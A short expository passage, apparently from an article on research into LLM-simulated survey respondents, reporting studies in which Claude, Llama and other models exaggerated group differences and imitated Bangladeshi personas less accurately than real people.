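Newer models still exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Claude and Llama models answered survey questions as people with various backgrounds. Political views explained 60–69% of the variation in the simulated people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with about 10% among real Americans. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), models played Bangladeshis of different religions, genders and political parties. The models answered culturally specific questions much less accurately than real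 people did, and raters preferred the real people's answers for every type of person.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B suggest that a bigger model isn't necessarily a better imitator. To run Wang and colleagues' test on a new model, another team would have to recruit members and non-members again. The researchers published their code and the models' answers but kept the participants' answers private, as their consent form required.
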